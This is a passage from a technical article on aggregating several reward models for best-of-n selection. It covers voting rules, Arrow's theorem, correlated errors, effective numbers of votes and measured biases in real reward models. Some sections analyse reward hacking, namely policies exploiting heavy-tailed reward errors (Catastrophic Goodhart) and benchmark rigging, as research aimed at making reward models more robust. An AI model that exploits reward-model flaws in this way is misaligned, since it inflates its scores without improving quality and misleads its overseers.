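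The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the five-model case, suppose the two models that rank the responses Q, R, P switch to Q, P, R. P's points rise from 6 to 8 while Q stays at 7, so P overtakes Q even though every model orders P and Q as before. The decoys E and F worked because of the same weakness.

This matters less in the estimation view. R's position may be evidence of how much better a model rates Q than P, and a good estimator could reasonably use it.

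### What scores from different models must have in common

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took the theorem as proof that populist democracy is impossible, while the economist Amartya Sen concluded that good social choices need more information than rankings contain. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) also consider richer information, including comparisons of well-being between people, the most promising way to avoid the theorem's impossibility result.

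Arrow's theorem still applies when reward models give scores instead of rankings, if each model's zero and unit are arbitrary. Suppose a rule may use only the scores of P and Q to compare those two responses. If a model scores P at 2 and Q at 1, multiplying its scores by 10 and subtracting 10 turns them into 10 and 0. The rule must treat both versions alike, so it can use only which response each model prefers, not the size of the gap.

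If the models share a common unit, their gains and losses can be added. If one model scores P higher than Q by 3 and two others each score P lower by 1, P has the higher total, regardless of where each model's zero lies. The mean-score rule can then satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator, because it uses more information than Arrow's theorem allows.

The lowest-score rule needs comparable levels instead: a score of 2 from one model must be better than a score of 1 from another. The gaps between scores don't need to be meaningful. In the earlier example, the first draft scored 4 and 1, and the second scored 2 and 2.5. Replacing all four scores with their logarithms reverses the order of the means, but the second draft has the higher minimum either way.

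Sen and the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers developed this approach in the 1970s. It classifies rules by which changes to the scores leave the result the same:

| Rule | What the models' scores must share | Changes that never affect the order |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, Copeland, Kemeny | nothing | a different increasing function for each model |
| Average z-score | nothing | a different zero and positive unit for each model |
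| Mean score | unit | a different zero for each model; one positive factor for all |
| Lowest score; median of an odd number of models | levels | one increasing function for all models |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | levels and unit | one shift and one positive factor for all models |
| Variance penalty with a fixed λ | levels and a fixed unit | one shift for all models |

Averaging z-scores puts the reward models' scores in a common unit, but that unit depends on the other responses in the pool. The rule therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the Borda count does.

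Bradley-Terry training in principle fixes the unit of each model's scores but not their zero point, so it suits the mean-score rule better than the rules that need score levels to be comparable across models.

In the compromise view, even the unit is questionable, because the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores may not reflect how much people benefit, as in the college-admissions example.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when both levels and differences in well-being can be compared between people, the available rules must ignore a range of concerns about how well-being is distributed.

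### Majority rules and cycles

The Copeland and Kemeny rules, like the Borda count, need only rankings. If a response beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote, it is called a Condorcet winner. Copeland and Kemeny always put that response first, but the Borda count may not. In the five-model case, P beats both Q and R by 3 votes to 2, but Q wins the Borda count.

This makes majority rules more resistant to decoys. Adding E and F to A, B and C changed the Borda winner from A to B. But models 1 and 3 still rank A first, so A wins every head-to-head vote by 2 to 1, however many short, weak responses we add. A also beats X by 2 to 1.

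Majority rules cancel opposing biases less well than the mean does. The length coefficients of +1, +1 and −2 that bias the median can also make a majority rule choose the worse response. A long response with quality 1 and length +2 gets scores of 3, 3 and −3, while a response of typical length with quality 2 gets 2 from every model. The mean scores match the true qualities of 1 and 2, but the long response wins the majority vote because two of the three models score it higher.

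Majorities can also contradict one another. Suppose three models rank the responses as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | P | Q | R |
| Model 2 | Q | R | P |
| Model 3 | R | P | Q |

Two models rank P above Q, two rank Q above R, and two rank R above P. Each model's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a Condorcet cycle. Each response has one Copeland win and 3 Borda points, so both rules produce a three-way tie. The three rankings in the table each disagree with 4 of the 9 pairwise judgments, and the other rankings disagree with 5, so the Kemeny rule also produces a three-way tie.

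With more models, the majorities in a cycle of three can differ in size. The Kemeny rule then overrules the smallest majority, whereas the Copeland rule ignores their size and leaves a tie. But the Kemeny rule is harder to compute. For 16 responses, the Copeland rule needs 120 head-to-head votes, while the Kemeny rule chooses among about 21 trillion possible rankings.

Halpern and colleagues describe another way to handle cycles, which is to draw a response at random from a maximal lottery. A lottery assigns a probability to each response. It is maximal if, when we draw one response from it and one from any other lottery, on average at least as many voters prefer the first as prefer the second. In the cycle above, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. When there is a strict Condorcet winner, it gives that response a probability of 1.

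Maximal lotteries also have a better worst-case guarantee than the Borda count when the goal is to maximize people's average reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and people's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model in which η controls how strongly choices depend on rewards. When η is large, the best possible policy's average reward is, in the worst case, at least about η times the Borda winner's. Halpern and colleagues report that if each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, and that maximal lotteries achieve this limit.

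### Unanimity while training a reward model

Researchers have also applied these conditions to the training of a single reward model, where the voters are usually annotators. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines linear reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of fixed numerical features. One example is a frozen language model with a trained linear scoring layer on top.

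Ge and colleagues tested two conditions, unanimity and pairwise-majority consistency. The second applies when a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and a linear reward can produce that ranking. It requires the trained reward model to produce the same ranking. They proved that Bradley-Terry training can violate both conditions, even when every annotator gives a complete ranking. The proof also covers other common convex loss functions.

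This is surprising because Bradley-Terry training with a free score for each response follows the Borda count, which respects unanimity. If every voter ranks P above Q, P gets more points than Q from each of them. The problem arises because a linear model uses the same weights for all responses.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show the mechanism with a single voter and a limit on the size of the weights. Suppose the voter gives weights of 0.5 and 1 to two features. The trained weights can point in any direction, but their squares must add up to 1. Bradley-Terry training on all three pairs gives weights of about 0.998 and 0.055:

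| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Voter's score | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The voter ranks R above Q, but the trained model ranks Q above R. P differs from Q and R by at least 1 on the first feature, while Q and R differ by only 0.1 on each feature. Training therefore reduces the loss most by putting nearly all the weight on the first feature. With several voters, disagreements can limit the weights in a similar way, because a large score gap in either direction increases the loss from some voters' choices.

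More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so a response that is less helpful and more harmful than another can still get a higher reward.

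They also show that better comparison data can help. If rewards are linear and at least two voters have different preferences, training respects unanimity when the differences between paired responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. A developer can rescale the differences to equal lengths, but covering every direction may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more.

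Pairwise-majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether developers should want it in this setting. If a share p of the votes follows one set of weights and the rest follow another, a majority-consistent rule must switch suddenly from one set to the other as p passes 50%, but a gradual compromise may be better.

### Building the conditions into training

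One remedy is to train only on the majority's choice for each pair. Ge and colleagues proved that this restores pairwise-majority consistency, but that no linear rule that uses only the majorities' choices can guarantee unanimity. They also found that the Kemeny rule loses unanimity when it is limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce.

The paper's own method fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it chooses the remaining response with the most Copeland wins among those that some linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference. The method satisfies both conditions, but it assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each annotator's ranking.

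*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) removes that assumption by adding an adjustment to each response's linear score. The method finds the smallest total adjustment that makes the scores match every unanimous and majority preference. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of the non-unanimous ones to break the cycle.

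These adjustments exist only for responses in the training data. To score new responses, a developer can keep only the linear part, which may violate the conditions. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each preference that the linear part gets wrong. They tested the method on data in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. In samples of 500 groups, the linear scores reversed 1.39% of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.51% for linear Bradley-Terry training. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.44% and 2.24%. The test measured how well the scores matched the preferences used for fitting, so it does not show whether the method works on new responses.

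An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, change the training loss to imitate a chosen voting rule. For the Kemeny rule, the loss on a comparison is

1 / [1 + exp(gap / τ)],

where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's, and τ is a positive constant. As τ shrinks, the loss approaches 0 for a correct order and 1 for a wrong one, so the total counts disagreements. The Bradley-Terry loss instead keeps growing with the size of a mistake. With τ at 1, a response that scores 10 too low to win its comparison costs about 1 under the Kemeny loss and 10 under the Bradley-Terry loss.

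The drawback of this limit is that a small correction to a very wrong score barely changes the Kemeny loss, so training does little to correct that score.

In An and colleagues' simulations with five to nine candidates, the Kemeny loss produced rankings much closer to the true Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry training did. When they mixed voters with different preferences, the Kemeny loss also chose the Condorcet winner whenever there was one. Its theoretical guarantee covers only rankings that the reward model can represent. Their loss for the Copeland rule has weaker theoretical support, because they prove that it gets each pair right when that pair is considered alone, but not that training on many pairs together produces the Copeland ranking. They did not test either loss on a language model.

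### When the voters are finished reward models

The violations of unanimity that Ge and colleagues found arise when one reward model is trained from many votes. They do not carry over to best-of-n with several finished reward models, because the combination rule can give each response its own score. The mean, median, lowest-score, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules therefore respect unanimity in this setting. The variance penalty can still violate it because of its formula, even though the scores are not constrained. If a developer trains a new reward model to imitate the ensemble, that model again scores all responses with shared parameters, so the original problem can return.

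The jury theorem, Arrow's theorem, the comparability conditions and majority cycles apply to finished models. But unanimity is less clearly desirable for models than for people. There is little reason to overrule a preference that everyone shares when the voters are people expressing what they want, but models are estimating quality, and they can all be wrong. All three models rank D above A, so any rule that respects unanimity must also rank D above A, even though D is worse.

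How much the models' agreement should count depends on how independent their errors are. If D and A are equally likely to be better beforehand, and three independent models that are each right 70% of the time all prefer D, the odds are 12.7 to 1 in D's favour. If the three models always make the same mistakes, the odds are only 2.3 to 1, the same as from a single model.

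## Why opposing errors cancel and shared errors survive

Most ensembles fall somewhere between independent and identical errors, and the variance of an average shows how much they gain from extra models.

With the scores on a common scale and the offsets removed, the earlier breakdown of a score becomes

rᵢ(y) = q(y) + eᵢ(y),

where q(y) is the true quality and eᵢ(y) is the model's error. The mean score of k models is q(y) + ē(y), where ē(y) is the average of their errors.

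### The variance of the mean error

Suppose each model's errors average zero over the responses to a prompt and have standard deviation s. Let ρ, which stood for a rank earlier, now be the average correlation between two models' errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are k variances of s², and k(k − 1) ordered pairs whose covariances average ρs². Dividing by k², because the mean divides the sum by k, gives

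variance of ē = s² × [1/k + (k − 1)ρ/k].

The bracket is the share of a single model's error variance that is left after averaging:

| Average correlation | 2 models | 3 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the correlation between errors is −1, two models' errors are exact opposites and their mean has no error, as with the length biases of models 1 and 2. At 0, errors cancel by chance, and the variance of the mean's error falls towards zero as more models are included. At 1, all the models make the same error, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

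The bracket also equals ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. When ρ is positive, extra models shrink only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρs². Each extra model also helps less, with the second removing (1 − ρ)/2 of a single model's variance and the third only (1 − ρ)/6. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found a similar pattern in groups of two to five language-model judges that rated sentiment and toxicity. The groups' average bias fell with every added judge, but the second judge helped most.

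Three or more models can't all fully oppose each other, because two models that both fully oppose a third must agree with each other. Since a variance can't be negative, ρ can't be lower than −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three models and −0.11 for ten. Larger ensembles can still cancel a bias completely if the models' biases balance. If the errors come from a single feature such as length, the mean error is the average coefficient times the feature, so it disappears only when the coefficients add up to zero.

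A related identity holds for every single response. As *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) explains, Krogh and Vedelsby showed in 1995 that

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the models − variance of their scores.

For three of the invented responses, this gives:

| Response | Average squared error of the models | Variance of the scores | Squared error of the mean |
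|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| X | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| D | 20.25 | 0 | 20.25 |

The mean's squared error is therefore never larger than the models' average squared error. The difference between the two is the variance of the scores, which is the error that averaging removes. For A, averaging removes all the error, so a variance penalty lowers the response's score for an error that the mean no longer contains. For D, the variance is zero, so averaging removes no error and the penalty has no effect. The penalty is useful for X, where the disagreement and the remaining error come from the same faulty score.

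### The effective number of votes

If k independent models reduce the error variance to s²/k, we can ask how many independent models would match a correlated ensemble. Setting s² divided by that number equal to the variance above gives

effective number of votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so models with an average correlation of 0.4 are never equivalent to more than 2.5 independent ones, however many are combined. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already identified such upper limits for estimates from related sources in general and described them as remarkably low.

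*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the number for nine language models from seven model families. In the main test, the models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The first five judges provided 90% of that. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The judges gave unanimous answers on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

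The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy raised the result only to 72.2%.

The nine judges were worth only 2.7 effective votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, so pairs that are ambiguous to people could explain only some of the correlation. Ten human labels were worth 5.8 effective votes on the full set. Using models from different developers didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most correlated pairs of judges combined models from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons between chatbot responses, a task closer to what reward models do, and found about 2.0 effective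 votes.

### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number of votes shows how much an ensemble gains over a typical member, but not how accurate the ensemble is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several groups of judges on the same 400 pairs of responses:

| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
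|---|---|---|---|
| Ten: five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Eleven: six frontier models and five small open ones | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models were the least independent group, with a correlation of 0.56, but their majority vote was the most accurate. Ties, which counted as wrong, partly explain the low result for the ten judges. A developer who chose the ensemble with the highest number of effective votes would still not have chosen the most accurate one.

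Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often a majority vote is wrong. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and no two models' errors are correlated. In one ensemble, either no model or exactly two are wrong on each question, with all four combinations equally likely. The majority is then wrong 75% of the time. In another, either exactly one model or all three are wrong on each question, again with all four combinations equally likely, and the majority is wrong 25% of the time. The average correlation is zero in both ensembles, so the formula gives three effective votes for each.

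*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 language models tested were wrong on the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics questions, so no vote among them could be right on those questions. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is rough because it comes from only 17 questions.

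Even the best possible rule for combining votes can face a limit like this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) assumes that each model errs when a hidden, normally distributed variable falls below a threshold, and that every pair of these variables has the same positive correlation. If each model is right 70% of the time and the correlation is 0.4, the error rate never falls below about 20%, however many models vote. If the models erred independently, as the jury theorem assumes, the error rate would approach zero as more models voted.

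### Disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

For continuous scores, Afrin and Shihab split the models' errors on a response into two parts. One is the mean error ē, which every model's error contains. The other is each model's deviation from that mean. The split for three invented responses is:

| Response | Errors of models 1, 2 and 3 | Mean error | Deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −2, 0 | 0 | 2, −2, 0 |
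| X | 12, 0, 0 | 4 | 8, −4, −4 |
| D | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

Averaging the models' scores keeps their mean error and removes each model's deviation from it. Their disagreement reflects only those deviations, because subtracting the mean score from each model's score cancels both the true quality and the mean error.

If all the models have the same error variance s² and no offsets of their own, their average disagreement is s²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k. This and the variance of the mean error add up to s², so for models of a given accuracy, less disagreement means that more error survives averaging. If the models' accuracy is unknown, little can be inferred from disagreement about how much error survives. Suppose four models share an error with variance 1, and each adds an independent error with variance 0.4. Their average disagreement is 0.3, and their mean error has variance 1.1. Four other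 models share no error, but each has an independent error with variance 4. Their average disagreement is ten times as large, at 3, but the variance of their mean error is slightly lower, at 1.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from an ensemble's scores can find the error its models share. Each score is the sum of a response's true quality and the model's error. If every list were truly better by some amount, and every model's error on it were lower by the same amount, the scores would stay the same. Any statistic computed from them would also stay the same, even though the shared error had changed. More responses, prompts or models don't help, because the same change would leave their scores unaltered too.

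In the invented case, D's three scores of 5.5 could come from a response of quality 1 that all three models overrate by 4.5, or equally well from an excellent response of quality 5.5 that all three score correctly. Only an assumption about the errors or outside evidence about quality, which a later section covers, can distinguish the two.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that a small assumption makes it possible to detect some shared errors without labelling any claims. They asked pairs of language models whether claims were true, and included claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both sentences, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one,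 because this looks just like correct agreement. On three data sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false.

A reward model that gives each response one number always ranks two responses the same way, so a developer can't find its errors by looking for inconsistent rankings. The developer could instead rewrite D as ordinary prose, and all three scores would fall from 5.5 to 1. This would reveal the list bonus, but it would prove an error only if the developer already knew that the format doesn't affect quality.

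### How far best-of-n can exploit the remaining error

A small mean error on a typical response can still matter, because best-of-n selects for high errors as well as high quality. Afrin and Shihab limit the damage by assuming that, over the responses the language model might write, large mean errors are no more likely than on a normal curve with variance v. The chance that one response's mean error exceeds t is then at most exp(−t²/(2v)). With n responses, the chance that any of them exceeds t is at most n times as large. This product becomes small only once t is above √(2v ln n), which leads to two bounds:

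expected overstatement of the winner's quality ≤ average offset + √(2v ln n),

expected loss compared with the best response in the pool ≤ 2√(2v ln n).

The second bound is twice as large because the winner's error may be unusually high while the best response's error is unusually low. The offset cancels because it is the same for every response to the prompt.

The first bound grows slowly with the number of responses because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. With v at 1 and the offset left out, the bound is 2.4 for 16 responses, 3.3 for 256 and 4.7 for 65,536. If errors follow a normal curve, v is s² divided by the effective number of votes. Nine reward models as correlated as Kohli's judges would then reach a single model's 16-response bound at about 420 responses, while nine independent models would reach it at about 69 billion. Correlation therefore removes most of an ensemble's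 protection against a long search.

These bounds are upper limits, and in Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bounds compare the winner only with the other responses in the pool. If training has turned every response into a list, the list bonus becomes part of the offset, which the bound on lost quality does not include. The bounds extend to a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors stay within the same limits at each step, which a policy in training may not ensure.

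The assumption about large errors matters most. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values much more often than normally distributed errors do. Suppose 1 response in 100,000 exploits a flaw that inflates its score by 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.06 from the starting model. The other 99% of its responses are no better than before. The paper proves that with heavy-tailed errors, the average reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero and quality stays the same.

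They tested two openly available reward models, and most of the evidence pointed to light tails. They note that a bounded reward prevents this failure, which is a reason to prefer percentiles and Borda shares to the mean of raw scores.

### Shared errors under the other rules

Switching from the mean to another rule doesn't remove a shared error. If every model overrates a response by the same amount, its mean, median and lowest score all rise by that amount. The variance and standard deviation of its scores don't change, so its penalised scores rise by the same amount too. The list bonus raises D's combined score from 1 to 5.5 under each of these rules.

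The Borda count and the majority rules don't pass on the full size of the error, but D still wins under them because all the models prefer it and these rules never overrule a unanimous preference. A rule that rejected D would have to do so. It would then also reject D if D really were the best response, because the scores would be the same.

The variance penalty can rank B above D even when every model scores D higher, but only if the size of the list bonus differs between models. Suppose the three models add 2, 4.5 and 10 points for a list instead of 4.5 each. D's scores become 3, 5.5 and 11, all higher than B's. Its mean is 6.5 and its variance 11.2, so with λ at 0.5 its penalised score is 0.9, and B wins with 2. Here the penalty happens to counteract the bias, but it would also penalise an excellent response if the models rewarded its quality by different amounts.

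Cautious rules are more reliable when at least one model doesn't have the bias. If model 3 gives no list bonus, D's scores are 5.5, 5.5 and 1. D still wins under the mean, the median and the Borda count. But D scores only 1 under the lowest-score rule and 1.75 under the variance penalty, so B wins under both.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a bias of this kind in 14 language models that checked feedback on students' programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four models objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. This rule still missed more than two thirds of the invalid comments, and Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

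### Limiting a strong opinion

One model with an unusually strong bias can also cause errors that remain after averaging. Using ranks instead of scores limits that model's influence. For example, if model 2's length coefficient is −3, its scores for A, B and C are −3, 2 and 6.5. The mean scores are then 1.67, 2 and 1.83, so the mean-score rule picks B, while the Borda count still picks A.

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, measured the same kind of protection on leaderboards, treating tests as voters and AI models as candidates. They calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to move a given model to the top. On a leaderboard with 24 tests and 4,507 models, the developer would typically need 13 tests if the leaderboard averaged scores, 12 if it used the median or majority votes, and 22 if it used each model's average win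 rate against the others, which gives the same order as the Borda count when there are no ties. Test scores have a maximum, unlike most reward models' scores, so one corrupted reward model could distort a mean more than one corrupted test could.

The same limit does harm when the extreme score is right. In the example with the coefficient of −3, the nine scores could be the same if A were long because it included a dangerous medical dose that only model 2 detects. A's true quality would then be −3, as model 2 scored it, so the mean-score rule would correctly choose B and the Borda count would choose A, the worst of the three. Because the scores are identical in both cases, a rule that uses only the scores must make the same choice in each and can't be right in both.

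A correct minority can also lose a vote among many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 language models. The majority answered only 84.3% correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A veto doesn't help here, because almost every answer has at least one model voting against it.

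### The rules against four kinds of error

The table shows which response each rule picks in four versions of the invented case. Response A is the best in all four. The variance penalty uses λ = 0.5.

| Rule | Opposing biases: A, B and C | Unequal scales: model 2's scores × 20 | One exploited model: X added | Shared bias: D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | A | C | X | D |
| Average z-score | A | A | A | D |
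| Median | A | A | A | D |
| Borda count | A | A | A | D |
| Copeland or Kemeny | A | A | A | D |
| Lowest score | B | A | B | D |
| Variance penalty | B | A | B | D |

When biases oppose each other, only the mean's result holds in any pool, provided the coefficients add up to zero and the models score in the same units. The other rules' choices depend on the numbers used here. If A had typical length, all three models would score it 3 and the two cautious rules would pick it.

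With unequal scales, only z-scores and rankings are sure to give the same result as before. The median and the two cautious rules pick A partly by luck. For example, the variance penalty favours A because model 2's large scores dominate the variance, and model 2 scores A lowest of the three responses. If we had multiplied model 1's scores instead, the mean would have picked A, since model 1 ranks the responses correctly.

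The results for X depend on how many models score it too high. If model 2 also gave X a 12, X would win under every rule in the table except the lowest score and the variance penalty.

A shared bias as large as D's misleads every rule in the table, but a smaller one would mislead only some of them. With a list bonus of 1.2, D would score 2.2 with every model. The mean, the median and the majority rules would still pick A, and the Borda count would tie A with D. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty would pick D. Both give A a combined score below 2.2 because the models disagree about length, but neither lowers D's score, because every model gives D the same undeserved bonus.

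## Opposing and shared biases measured in reward models

In the invented example, we chose numbers that made the length biases cancel and the list bonus survive. For real reward models, researchers have to measure which biases oppose each other and which point the same way.

### Agency and communion

The base model is one source of opposing biases. After seeing one reward model favour "Love" and another "Freedom", Christian and colleagues tested whether the difference was general. They took ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, and wrote 54 versions of a question, half asking for the greatest or best thing and half for the worst. Each model scored 263 words from a list that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words, such as "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends", concern relationships. Christian and colleagues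 compared the words' ranks, so differences in the models' zero points and units did not matter.

The Llama-based models leaned towards agency and the Gemma-based models towards communion. Both leanings reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the families differ in values and not just in how they score certain words. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, so the families overlap a great deal. If two normal distributions with equal spread are that far apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

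Among the ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both families put more communion words than agency words at the top, so Llama-based models lean towards agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones.

A second word list, on moral values, gave a less clear result. When the question asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

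The probabilities that the pretrained language models give these words already differ in the same way. Christian and colleagues also compared Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters in 21 pairs. In every pair, "Freedom" was more typical of Llama and "Love" of Gemma, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How far preference data narrows the gap

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma with the same data and settings. One pair of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same.

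Further pairs of models were trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second collection, and the gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close most of the gap. The choice of collection mattered little.

That figure may not apply to other models. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion more than those built on Gemma, and training on 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either family. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The developer had trained them to keep the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

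### Combining the two families

Christian and colleagues did not combine Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, so the effect of mixing them is inferred from how the combination rules work.

If a Llama-based model scores an answer about freedom 1 point higher than an equally good answer about love, and a Gemma-based model scores it 1 point lower, the two answers have equal mean scores and the biases cancel. The lists of top words suggest a less even balance. If both models favour the answer about love, one by 0.5 and the other by 2, the mean still favours it by 1.25. The result also depends on the units of each model's scores, which cannot be inferred from ranks.

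Mean rank can be calculated more directly, because Christian and colleagues measured ranks. In an ensemble with equal numbers of models from each family, a word's mean rank is halfway between its averages in the two families. With six Llama-based models and four Gemma-based ones, it is closer to the Llama average. But if the pool contains only two answers and all the models in each family prefer a different one from the other family, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. The answer preferred by the six Llama-based models then always wins, and the Gemma-based models' opposing bias has no effect.

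Adding a third family would not necessarily improve the balance. With one model each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the Gemma and Qwen models would both lean towards communion relative to the Llama model.

A midpoint between the families may not be what people want. Christian and colleagues compared the families with each other, not with people's answers to the same questions. If people favour communion as strongly as the Gemma-based models do, adding Llama-based models makes the ensemble worse. Weak evidence suggests that the best position is somewhere in between. During training on the same human preferences, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for some agency words, and the Llama-based model raised its scores for some communion words. But the Qwen-based model did not move closer to the other two.

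### Length and formatting

Reward models also differ in the direction of their length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Three came from Skywork, one came from AllenAI, and an older one used DeBERTa, a small language model. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words on average). If length had no effect, a reward model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

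All five models showed a significant length bias. The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing between answers of similar length, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models preferred the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create a bias against longer answers.

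The direction also depends on the task. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used the same five models to score 64 responses to each of 512 chat prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.17 for the DeBERTa model, 0.07 to 0.13 for the Skywork models and −0.06 for the AllenAI model. Longer chat answers may really be better, so these correlations do not measure bias alone.

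*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test based on human votes, using pairs of chatbot answers in which people had preferred the shorter answer and it had no more formatting than the other. Five reward models agreed with the human choice in 22.9%, 36.2%, 20.3%, 50.7% and 34.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote of the five would be right about 20% of the time. Even if their errors overlapped in the most favourable way, it would be right at most 55% of the time. Some of the human votes were probably mistakes, and choosing only pairs where people rejected the longer answer makes such mistakes more common, but they can't easily explain accuracies near 20%.

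A split of ordinary benchmark pairs shows that one bias can be individual while another is shared. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared accuracy when the better answer had more of a feature and when it had less:

| Reward model | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Better answer has more exclamation marks | Better answer has fewer |
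|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 89.9% | 89.3% | 94.3% | 85.6% |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | 95.1% | 77.9% | 90.8% | 71.1% |
| INF (70 billion) | 96.7% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 90.7% |

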